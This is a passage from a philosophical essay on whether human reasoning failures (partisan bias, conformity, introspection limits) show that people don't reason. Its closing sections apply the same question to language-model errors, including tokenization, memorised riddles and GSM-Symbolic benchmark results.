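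Other studies have found even less. Erik Peterson and his colleagues paid for correct answers and reduced the partisan divide only slightly (PsyPost, *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, 2020). Subjects who could earn money were also just as likely as the rest to choose a partisan news source. With money at stake, someone who privately knew that her party's story was false would have had a good reason to look elsewhere. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study suggesting that Americans who disagreed about the economy after the 2024 election may have meant what they said. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), Graham and Yair treat expressive responding as real but acknowledge that some studies of politically sensitive questions have found no trace of it.

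Treating the paid answer as the sincere one is also a problem. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman call the evidence for insincerity "limited and ambiguous", and argue that partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that hardly changes. A voter might say that unemployment rose under a president she dislikes, but say that it fell when offered two dollars for a correct answer. She still dislikes him as much as before, and if asked why, she may bring up the national debt. The payment has corrected her answer to one question, but her attitude to the president still doesn't depend any more on the facts.

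An accurate answer given for pay is good evidence that a person can get the fact right, but much weaker evidence that facts of that kind normally determine what she thinks.

### The gun table with a dollar attached

Questions about the unemployment rate mostly test memory. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested inference instead. They used a table like the one about the gun ban, but it compared COVID-19 cases in cities that had or hadn't required face masks. The study had 3,050 participants and took place in May 2021, when masks were a partisan issue in the United States. About two-thirds were told in advance that they would earn a dollar for reading the table correctly.

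The dollar barely changed accuracy, which differed by about a tenth of a percentage point between the paid and unpaid groups. In the researchers' statistical model, the predicted share of correct answers was between 34% and 49% for every combination of payment, numeracy and politics that they reported, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Bias shrank a little with payment, but neither group's change was large enough to rule out chance. The gap between welcome and unwelcome tables fell from 15 points to 9 among the more numerate, and from 4 points to slightly below zero among the less numerate.

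When Chung and colleagues split the sample by politics, which they had not planned to do, payment seemed to reduce bias a great deal among conservatives and increase it among the more numerate liberals. In an earlier experiment by Khanna and Sood (2018), which used figures on concealed handguns, payment reduced bias among liberals but not among conservatives. These nearly opposite patterns in small subgroups look a lot like noise, though there may be some reason why masks and guns differ in this way.

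This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that partisans could read the table if they cared to. In the original experiment by Kahan and colleagues, most people failed even the skin-cream version. If most people don't know that they need to compare proportions, they have no ability that loyalty could suppress or a dollar could restore. A fairer test would recruit only people who had already solved several neutral tables, give them all a political one, and pay half of them to read it correctly.

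### When people want the rule to be false

Experimenters can also change which answer a subject would like to be true, without offering money. The best-known example uses the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The subject hears the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. She then has to say which cards she must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

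Most people choose the A, or the A and the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The 4 and the K don't need checking, because the rule allows an even number to be paired with any letter and a consonant with any number. Only about one person in ten gets this right, and for decades psychologists have cited the puzzle as evidence that people are bad at elementary logic.

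Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave people rules they would hate to find true. In one experiment the rule implied that the subject would die young, and in another it supported a threatening stereotype. These subjects did far better on the task than others whose rules were harmless or pleasant.

Suppose the rule is that everyone with a certain personality trait dies early, and a woman has just learned that she has the trait. Four cards, each standing for a person, read "has the trait", "lacks the trait", "died early" and "lived long". She badly wants to find someone with the trait who lived long, so she turns over "has the trait" and "lived long", which are the right cards for testing the rule. Someone with no stake in the matter tends to look for cases that fit the rule, and turns over "died early".

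A motive improved performance here, whereas loyalty made it worse with the gun table. In both cases people looked harder for a flaw in a claim they disliked. Looking for flaws is the correct method on Wason's task, so bias led these subjects to the right answer, and we shouldn't give them too much credit for logic. The woman might well have neglected "lived long" if the rule had promised people like her a long life. Still, the usual explanation of failure on this task was that people don't see why a counterexample matters, or can't work out where one might be. Many of the threatened subjects could do both without any instruction in logic.

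### Working it out together

Other people cause errors in Asch's experiment, but they can also help people correct errors in reasoning. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a version of Wason's task to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups solved it.

Perhaps each successful group just happened to include someone who could solve the puzzle alone. If 9% of students can, the chance that a group includes at least one of them is about 38% for a group of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% for a group of six. Even if every solver had persuaded everyone else, such groups would account for only a little over half of the successes. But the 9% figure is uncertain, because it represents only three of 32 people. If the true rate were 20%, the chances would be 67% for a group of five and 74% for a group of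 six, which is close to the groups' actual success rate.

In either case, solvers must usually have started in the minority, often alone. If the students had been conforming as Asch's subjects did, most groups would have settled on the popular wrong answer. Moshman and Geil attribute the improvement to the students' reasoning with one another rather than to imitation or peer pressure.

A less flattering explanation is that people who have the right answer are also more confident, and the rest defer to whoever sounds most certain. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They focused on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that someone can demonstrate. For example, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking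 at an unmarried person?

The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

In two of their experiments, Trouche and colleagues gave people working alone a written argument against the answer they had chosen. The text gave no hint of how confident its author was. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone who read an argument for a wrong answer adopted it. In groups, too, members with the right answer tended to persuade the others even when they weren't the most confident. So most of these people could tell a good argument from a bad one, although they hadn't come up with the good one themselves.

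Political discussion is less encouraging. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to talk about global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, met in separate groups. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The views they wrote down anonymously shifted in the same way, so they weren't only trying to please their neighbours.

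The students with the cards disagreed with one another, had no reason to prefer one answer, and could check a proposed solution for themselves. The citizens of Boulder, by contrast, mostly agreed before they started, cared about the outcome, and could not prove anyone right about affirmative action.

Becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake. A woman from Boulder who hears four good arguments for civil unions that are new to her has some reason to be surer of her view. If she makes a mistake, it is forgetting that a room full of liberals was unlikely to produce the best arguments against civil unions.

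Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate the influence of arguments from the influence of the people making them. Their subjects were mostly undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University, which had fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, during a child abuse scandal. The researchers asked each of 34 students for their private opinion on whether the university should have fired him, before and after the student spent 30 to 45 minutes in a group where everyone else took the opposite view.

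About a third of the 34 students changed their minds because of information that the group gave them in discussion, and Mallinson and Hatemi could not separate the effect of that information from the effect of social pressure. Another 10% responded only to social pressure, and 10% only to information, but these figures are very uncertain because each represents only three or four people. When a friend makes a good point, we seem to listen both because it's a good point and because she's a friend.

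### Does an incentive reveal an ability or only buy effort?

A sceptic can accept all of these recoveries and still doubt that they reveal reasoning that loyalty had suppressed. Perhaps payment just makes a subject try harder, and her ordinary answers involved no reasoning at all.

More effort does not always correct errors in reasoning. Economists tested whether very large rewards would reduce well-known reasoning errors, unrelated to politics, among 1,236 college students in Nairobi. One test used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some students could earn more than a month's income for good answers, a hundred times the usual laboratory payment. They spent 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved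 only slightly or not at all.

These students had good reason to care and no group to please. Apart from the money, the same is true of the many people who misread the table about a skin cream in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues. Neither loyalty nor laziness explains such failures very well. Most of these people had probably never learned the method or didn't notice that the problem called for it. Not knowing the method is a real limit on what they can do, but a narrow one, since a short lesson on comparing proportions might fix it.

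The limits of payment also help to answer the sceptic, because an offer of two dollars contains no information about the unemployment rate or about which headlines are true. A person who does better because of the offer must already have had the relevant knowledge or skill, which the extra effort put to use. In a discussion, however, the group may supply the answer. A student who chose the right cards after the group discussion in Moshman and Geil's experiment may not have been able to find them alone. But if she changed her mind because she saw why the 7 mattered, and would have rejected a bad argument for the 4, she was reasoning by the thin definition, and probably by Boghossian's as well.

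## Could these failures show that people do not reason?

Someone who gives the right answer and a good reason for it may have reached the answer by habit, or by copying a friend, and thought of the reason only when somebody asked. If people usually answer this way, their good answers are much weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem, and their failures under pressure are not surprising.

### Do people know why they think what they think?

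In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't know what led them to a judgement. In one of their studies, an interviewer asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had influenced their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

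In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold and intolerant. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, so disliking him had made the students find them irritating, rather than the reverse. A voter who says she dislikes a senator because of his record on roads may be making the same mistake.

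Nisbett and Wilson think people asked for their reasons mostly guess, picking a plausible cause much as an outsider would. For example, 86% of the students who read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel said that a description of a filthy crib had made the scene more powerful. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how powerful other readers found the scene. Students who had read the scene without the description predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group wrongly reported.

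People can even change their minds without noticing. In 1970 the psychologists Bem and McConnell got students to write essays against their own opinions, while making them feel they had chosen to. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and that their subjects may sometimes have been partly right. In one study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, with Tide as the intended answer. On average, pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the words, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But at those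 rates, about half of the students who said Tide would have said it anyway. For the other half, their mother's detergent may have influenced the answer along with the word pair.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a reply published in 2025, makes a more basic objection. It distinguishes the process of deciding from its causes, and argues that sceptics have tested people's knowledge of the causes. A shopper may know that she looked at each pair in turn and chose the last, without knowing that the order influenced her.

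People do better when researchers ask about the process itself. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each had actually mattered. The average correlation between the two was at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, whereas 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. When people chose between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

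Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were just inferring their preferences from their choices, as anyone could, by showing each person's choices to a stranger and paying the stranger to work out what had mattered. The strangers did noticeably worse than the participants. Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the features. Only 35% to 47% got this completely right, though guessing would have produced about 17%. The researchers also helped participants by giving them a list of features and telling them at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

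These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. People seem to know quite well how they weighed the things they meant to weigh, but to miss influences that nobody would give as a reason. Party loyalty can be either a factor people knowingly weigh or an influence they miss. The councillor in the earlier example, who misread the accident figures for her own party's road scheme, may know that she trusts her party on roads but may not know that seeing its name at the top of the page made her stop calculating sooner.

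A person can reason her way to a conclusion and still be wrong about how she reached it. A doctor may diagnose appendicitis from a patient's symptoms and then, when asked how she did it, recite the textbook procedure instead of what she did. On the thin definition, whether she reasoned depends on whether different symptoms would have led her to a different diagnosis. Boghossian's thick definition is harder to satisfy because it depends on why she drew the conclusion, and given Nisbett and Wilson's findings, we can't simply take her word for that.

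### The lawyer and the judge

Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) makes a similar argument about morality. It describes Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong, and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the couple used contraception. They say the two will be hurt, although the story says they weren't. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

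Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge deciding a case. A friend's opinion can produce a judgement without any argument. If she tells you how badly Robert treated her, you will probably think worse of him without wondering about his side of the story.

The evidence from Julie and Mark is weaker than its fame suggests. Haidt's original study had only 30 participants and was never peer reviewed. At first 20% said that what the siblings did was all right, and 32% said so after an interviewer argued with them. The other 68% counted as dumbfounded. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, point out that many of them may not have believed that the siblings came to no harm. Someone who thinks incest tends to ruin families has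 a reason to condemn it, and reading that these siblings were unharmed need not change her mind. Others may have objected on principle, which is also a reason. After accounting for both possibilities, Royzman and colleagues estimated that almost no one was really dumbfounded.

Royzman and colleagues also suggest why people said they had no reasons. The interviewer kept insisting that nobody was harmed, and it would have been rude, or at least awkward, to keep replying that somebody probably was. They compare this to Asch's experiment. If they are right, some of the apparent evidence that people don't reason about morality instead shows that people don't like contradicting an experimenter.

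Haidt writes that people "undeniably engage in moral reasoning", and in his model one person's arguments can change another's intuitions. He also allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement on their own, though he thinks this is rare and happens mostly when the first intuition is weak. So his view is a version of the claim that people reason but get their conclusions from elsewhere. It also depends on a fairly demanding definition of reasoning. For Haidt, reasoning is conscious and has steps, so a quick intuition doesn't count even if it responds to the right features of the case.

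### An improviser with nothing underneath

Haidt's comparison of reasoning to a lawyer assumes that people already have a judgment for it to defend. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, denies this. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that the mind makes up beliefs and desires as it goes along, to explain what we are doing, and that there are no deeper ones behind them. Blackmore and Troscianko (2021), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what*, trace his argument to research on vision. People can miss very large changes in a picture, which suggests that we take in much less at any moment than we seem to. Chater thinks that the rich inner world of motives and convictions is the same sort of illusion.

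One example of what he has in mind is an experiment that the Swedish psychologist Petter Johansson and others published in 2005. The researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Most people didn't notice, and some explained their choice by mentioning features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

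If Chater is right, a partisan may have no opinion about a gun ban until somebody asks. But an opinion made up on the spot can still respond to evidence, just as a jazz pianist's improvised notes depend on the chords. If a person makes up her opinion while looking at a table of figures, and would have made up a different one from different figures, she meets the thin definition of reasoning. Chater himself denies that improvisation leads to mental chaos.

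His view also conflicts with other sceptics' arguments. A popular explanation of partisan mistakes is that a hidden loyalty decides what people will conclude. Someone who denies that hidden motives exist can't also use them to explain why the councillor misread her table. But a reader can accept that people improvise without accepting that they have no desires, motives or fears. The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein, who reviewed the book in 2018, liked the first idea but balked at the second.

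### If trivial things change how people think

A different sceptical argument concerns intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes an approach that starts by evaluating the virtues and vices of thinkers and communities. This approach assumes that people have fairly stable intellectual characters. Situationists doubt this because experiments show that small features of a situation can affect how people behave.

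In 2012 the philosopher Mark Alfano applied the doubt to intellectual virtues. A person with intellectual courage should say what she sees even if nobody agrees. Most of Asch's subjects did so on some trials and not on others. Alfano suggests that people have something much narrower, such as courage that lasts until several others unanimously disagree.

Olin and Doris (2014) argue in *Vicious minds* that trivial changes in context produce unsettling changes in how well people think. This creates a dilemma for anyone who explains knowledge in terms of intellectual virtue. If a virtue has to work across many situations, few people are reliable enough to have it. If it only has to work in narrow conditions, such as reading a table in good light about a subject one doesn't care about, many people have it, but it hardly seems a virtue.

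Not every reported effect of this kind has replicated. In 2007 psychologists reported that students did better on trick questions when the font was hard to read. But other researchers pooled many later experiments on thousands of people and found no such effect. The effect of a unanimous majority is much better established, but having several people contradict you is not a trivial circumstance.

The situationists also ask for more than this question requires. Someone may lack the courage to contradict her friends and still be able to see that they are wrong. The size of a change matters as well as its cause. The 9-point partisan gap in the best test of the gun table could matter in an election, but we would expect a larger gap if loyalty replaced reasoning altogether. Axtell, who defends virtue epistemology against Olin and Doris, still thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention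 to the gap between how people should think and how they do.

### Can any experiment show that people reason badly?

While these writers think experiments reveal how little people reason, the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no experiment could show people's basic reasoning ability to be faulty. His argument, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), borrows Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. It goes roughly like this:

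1. To say that people reason badly, an experimenter needs a standard of good reasoning.
2. The only way to justify a standard is to start from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are good, and adjust the general principles and the particular intuitions until they agree. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium.
3. A theory of people's reasoning competence starts from the same intuitions and tidies them up in the same way, as a linguist works out a grammar from what speakers find acceptable.
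4. So the standard of good reasoning and the theory of competence must agree.
5. So a wrong answer can never show that the competence is faulty.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he attributed them to temporary obstacles such as inattention, to a lack of schooling in some technical subject, or to experimenters applying the wrong standard. Some of this is sensible. The driver who gives up her own reading of a distant sign when four passengers disagree has made no mistake, and an experimenter who marked her down would be applying the wrong standard.

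Stephen Stich, a philosopher who had worked with Nisbett on this question, attacked step 2. Suppose a gambler sees a fair roulette wheel land on red six times and bets on black because he thinks black is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, since earlier spins don't change the odds. But the gambler may accept both the particular bet and the general principle that a long run makes a change more likely. His principles and intuitions then agree, and thinking it over may only make him more confident, so by step 2 his reasoning would be good.

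Cohen could say that the gambler hasn't thought hard enough and would give up the principle if he considered more cases. Perhaps he would, but we would need an experiment to find out, and Cohen wanted to establish the conclusion without one.

Stein (1994), in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, found the argument appealing at first but unconvincing, and he developed his criticism in a book, *Without Good Reason* (1996). The adjustment in step 2 can be narrow, using only ordinary people's intuitions, or wide, also using what we know from mathematics, science and philosophy. Narrow adjustment leaves the gambler's fallacy in place for anyone who finds it convincing. Wide adjustment can remove it, because probability theory and the casino's accounts count against it. But most people's reasoning competence doesn't include probability theory, so that competence can differ from the standard,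 and step 4 fails.

The comparison with grammar also fails, because correct grammar depends on how people speak. If English speakers all came to say "I swimmed yesterday", then "swimmed" would be correct English, but a roulette wheel's past spins would not affect the next one even if everyone believed they did.

### Mistakes that better reasoners avoid

If Cohen can't rule out faulty competence in advance, we need a way to look for it. In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed checking who makes the mistakes.

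Suppose 30 out of 100 people get a problem wrong. If all 100 have the ability, and each has a 30% chance of slipping on any problem, about nine of those 30 will get a second problem wrong, the same rate as everyone else. But if those 30 never learned the method, nearly all of them will get the second one wrong too. Stanovich and West found that real errors were partly predictable, which means many of them weren't random slips. On many standard problems, people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability made fewer errors, and people who did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on others.

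This also answers Cohen's complaint about wrong standards. If the experimenter's answer were wrong, we might expect the people who understand the problem best to reject it. Stanovich (1999) argues that the complaint is weaker when better understanding or greater ability brings people closer to the experimenter's answer. The experimenters may be mistaken on some problems where it doesn't.

But predictable errors don't always mean an ability is missing. Someone who knows how to do a calculation but is always careless will also make more mistakes than others, problem after problem. Stanovich and West themselves found that people's habits of mind, such as willingness to consider other views, predicted their answers even after they controlled for cognitive ability.

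People who are better with numbers reliably do better on the table of four numbers, so by this argument its basic difficulty isn't due to slips. But in the best test so far, numeracy made no difference to the gap in performance between welcome and unwelcome answers. That gap therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of skill, which is some reason to look for its cause in loyalty or prior belief.

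These disputes became known as the rationality wars. They set psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented biases, against evolutionary psychologists and their allies, who thought the human mind was well adapted to the problems it had evolved to solve. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that, apart from their more dramatic statements, the two sides disagreed much less than they seemed to.

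The first group showed that people make many mistakes on certain problems, and most of the second group accepted this. The second group showed that people do much better when the same problems come in a more natural form, which most of the first group could accept. For example, many people commit the conjunction fallacy by judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Far fewer do so when asked how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Neither result shows that people are simply rational or irrational, and each helps to explain the other. Samuels and colleagues think that some real disagreements remain, including over which standard of reasoning is correct.

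### Good reasoning that goes wrong in company

So far, groups have appeared mainly as an obstacle to reasoning. But according to two well-known accounts, people fail in groups because of how their reasoning normally works.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved for argument, to find reasons that will persuade other people and to judge the reasons they give. This would explain why we are lazy and one-sided about our own arguments. We have little reason to search for every flaw in our case if the person we are arguing with will do it for us. We are more demanding about other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one can harm us.

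On this account, Haidt's lawyer is doing nothing wrong, because a court needs lawyers who argue one side, provided there is also an opposing lawyer and a jury. The councillor would misread the figures for her party's scheme and check no further, but she would notice the same mistake if an opponent made it about his party's scheme. A council with members of both parties could then reach a better reading than any member would alone, but a meeting of her own party would not, because nobody in it would have a reason to object.

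The results in the last two sections fit this quite well. Liberals and conservatives were better at finding flaws in each other's arguments than in their own, and students who failed a logic puzzle alone often accepted the right answer when someone explained it. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, similarly describes people as recognising sound conclusions rather well but being worse at producing them. He suggests that people often go wrong because they consider only part of the problem. Looking only at the patients who used the cream is an example.

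Mercier and Sperber's claim about evolution is harder to test, because we can't observe how our ancestors argued. Dawes's explanation also predicts much of the same behaviour without relying on that claim. But we don't need the evolutionary claim to show that people reason. People can judge arguments they wouldn't have thought of, and judging whether an argument works is itself reasoning.

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy instead attributes many false beliefs to people's surroundings, where unreliable people have come to look trustworthy. Nobody can check most of what they believe, so everyone has to rely on people they trust, and those people's opinions are real evidence. On Levy's view, many people who believe false things about vaccines or the climate have responded reasonably to the evidence they had.

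Deferring to others can be reasonable. Suppose the councillor and four of her colleagues each read tables like this one correctly six times in ten. She thinks the scheme has failed, but all four colleagues think it has worked. If she thought success and failure equally likely beforehand, and they each worked it out separately, each colleague's reading multiplies the odds that the scheme has worked by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and her own reading cancels one of the four. The odds that her colleagues are right are then 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 77%, so she should probably change her mind.

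But suppose all four got their view from the same press release, whose author was also right six times in ten. Then their four opinions count as one, and the odds are even. Colleagues in the same party often get their views from a shared source like this. Levy might reply that she often can't tell whether her colleagues worked it out separately, and that deferring to them is still the best she can do.

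Levy's account can't explain everything that partisans do. If a partisan gives her party's answer because she thinks it is the most likely to be true, offering her money for a correct answer shouldn't change it, but in several experiments payment did change partisans' answers. Deference also can't explain why people conform more in public than in private, since the majority is no better informed when it can hear their answers. But some of the bias that remains when partisans are paid may well be honest deference, which is a kind of reasoning.

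### What does it take to have an ability?

The sceptics and their critics often misunderstand one another because "can" has several meanings. A tennis champion who has left her racket at home can play tennis in one sense but not in another. Philosophers say that she has the general ability but lacks the specific one, which also requires the right opportunity and equipment. The councillor has the general ability to read accident tables if she would read them correctly in a reasonable range of ordinary conditions. She may still lack the specific ability to read this table while her party leader waits for her answer. Her mistake is good evidence about her specific ability but weaker evidence about her general ability.

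Masking, in which something interferes with what would otherwise happen, is slightly different from a missing opportunity. A glass wrapped in thick packaging can fall down the stairs without breaking, but it is still fragile. Similarly, the councillor has the table, the time and the skill, and if loyalty makes her stop at her first impression, she still has the ability, but it is masked.

Ernest Sosa, one of the founders of virtue epistemology, divides a competence into three parts, which he calls its seat, shape and situation. In his example of driving, the seat is the basic skill, which a good driver keeps even when she is asleep. The shape is her condition at the time, such as being awake and sober. The situation is her surroundings, such as a dry road and enough light. She is fully competent to drive only when she has all three, but a skid on ice doesn't show that she lacks the basic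 skill.

For the councillor, the seat is knowing how and when to compare proportions. Her shape is poor if she is tired, or too angry at the opposition to concentrate. Her situation is poor if her colleagues are reading over her shoulder. The same loyalty can therefore interfere with her reasoning in more than one way, and each calls for a different remedy. Working alone would help if the problem is her colleagues, and a good night's sleep might help if it is her anger.

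The difficult case is a loyalty so old and thorough that it has changed what she counts as evidence. Suppose she no longer sees figures against her party as a reason to think anything, in any room or mood. Then the problem is in the seat. Her loyalty has become part of how she weighs things, so it would be misleading to say that it hides an ability to weigh such figures. She may still reason very well about everything else. We can't use Sosa's distinction alone to identify which of these councillors we have met, but we can use it to work out what to change to find out.

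### When is "performance error" a fair excuse?

These explanations make it easy to excuse too much. A psychic who can't read minds in a laboratory may say that sceptics in the room mask her powers. If we can dismiss any experimental failure of human reasoning as a "performance error", we should be able to dismiss her failure in the same way.

Her excuse fails because the only sign of the interference is that she failed. There is no test that she passes when nobody could be cheating, and when the sceptics leave, the safeguards against cheating leave with them. To excuse a failure, then, we need three things that the psychic can't offer:

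1. *Independent evidence of the ability.* The person succeeds at similar tasks elsewhere, in ways that luck, memory or copying can't easily explain.
2. *An identified interfering factor.* There is something specific that could have caused the failure, and we have some reason to believe in it besides the failure itself.
3. *Recovery when that factor is removed.* Performance improves without anyone supplying the answer or teaching the method.

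The third is often difficult to do. A dollar payment may be too small to overcome a loyalty, so if performance doesn't recover, that doesn't prove the ability is missing. Without any recovery, though, the interfering factor remains a guess.

Asch's experiment does not show that people can't compare two lines. In a replication in Bern, the experimenters controlled the majority's answers, and people judged the lines almost perfectly when the majority answered correctly. Other experiments have found less conformity when people answer in private.

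Most people who misread the table about guns do not pass. A majority of people also misread the skin-cream version, where loyalty can't explain the mistake, and paying people to read such tables correctly hardly helps. These are real but narrow gaps in competence, and Cohen was wrong to think that no experiment could find one.

The excuse fits the most numerate tenth of people better. Most of them read the table about the cream correctly, so they know the method, and a political stake could plausibly interfere with their use of it. The excuse is reasonable for this group but unproven, because researchers have not yet run the payment test on people who have first solved several neutral tables.

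Answers to questions about unemployment and the national debt are an intermediate case. Small payments removed part of the partisan bias among people who knew something about politics. The part they removed passes all three checks. The rest may be ignorance, honest deference or a loyalty that would take more than two dollars to shift.

### Which conclusions about people survive?

The claim that people never reason fails because habit and imitation don't explain why good written arguments changed many people's answers to logic puzzles while bad ones changed hardly any. A sceptic can still say that people seldom reason in the thick sense. That may be true, but mistakes under social pressure don't support it, and Nisbett and Wilson give us good reason not to settle it by asking people.

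A mild version of the claim that people reason only in some conditions is true. Some people stop working on a problem they could solve when they face a unanimous majority, or when their first impression suits their side. The stronger claim, that partisans stop weighing figures as soon as politics is involved, doesn't fit the results, because being good with numbers still helps them read unwelcome tables. It may be true of a few people on a few questions.

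People plainly reason unreliably, and politics explains only a small part of this. More people get the problem about skin cream wrong because they don't compare the proportions than get the problem about guns wrong because of their party.

The remaining sceptical possibility, that people reason but get their conclusions from elsewhere, is the most serious. It seems right about some moral judgements, and about voters who change their reasons for disliking a president but never their opinion of him. It is less convincing about how people read tables and judge headlines, where evidence changes their answers a good deal and loyalty changes them somewhat less. The same woman may read a table of accident figures correctly and accept that her party's road scheme has failed, yet keep voting for the party and think of her reasons later.

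## Do the errors of language models show that they do not reason?

People who deny that language models reason usually rely on some form of the robustness argument. They take a failure as a sign that something other than reasoning explains the model's successes. They usually suggest that the model has memorised the answers, as the student who did well only on her own tutor's tests may have done.

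Grzankowski and colleagues think a language model's errors can be the basis of a good argument that it does not reason. Whether the argument works in a given case depends on what else could have caused the error.

### What else could explain a failure?

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model works with a code for each chunk rather than with letters. Asking it to count the r's is a little like asking someone to spell a word she has only heard. Grzankowski and colleagues think the mistake is closer to a problem of perception than of thought.

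A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if models with that ability would often fail too. Suppose there is an even chance that a model can count, and that a model that can count gets a question like this wrong 10% of the time, while one that can't gets it wrong 60% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that the model can count is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 14%. But if tokens make even a model that can count fail half the time, the chance after a wrong answer is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.3), or about 45%. If tokens hid the letters completely, both kinds of model would fail equally often, and a wrong answer would leave the chance at 50%.

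Memory is a much better explanation of some other mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son goes to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when people changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash, or made it clear that the surgeon was a man. The prompt contained everything the models needed to avoid the mistake. To find out whether models also answer unfamiliar problems from memory, we need problems with no famous answer.

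Testers therefore try to write new questions, but Grzankowski and colleagues ask how new a question has to be. If a tester changes only the names in an old problem, the old solution still works. But a tester who requires questions unlike anything in the model's training demands more of the model than we demand of people, who learn to do long division by practicing on similar problems.

Some critics think we don't need to test whether language models reason, because the models only predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply with the unfinished sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word here is a logic problem. A model could become good at such predictions by learning some logic or by learning a shortcut. Both are next-token prediction, so we have to look at what models do to find out which they have learned.

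### School arithmetic with the details changed

One way to look is to take questions that a model may have memorised and change the details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with a popular set of grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but makes no difference to the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested:

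| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

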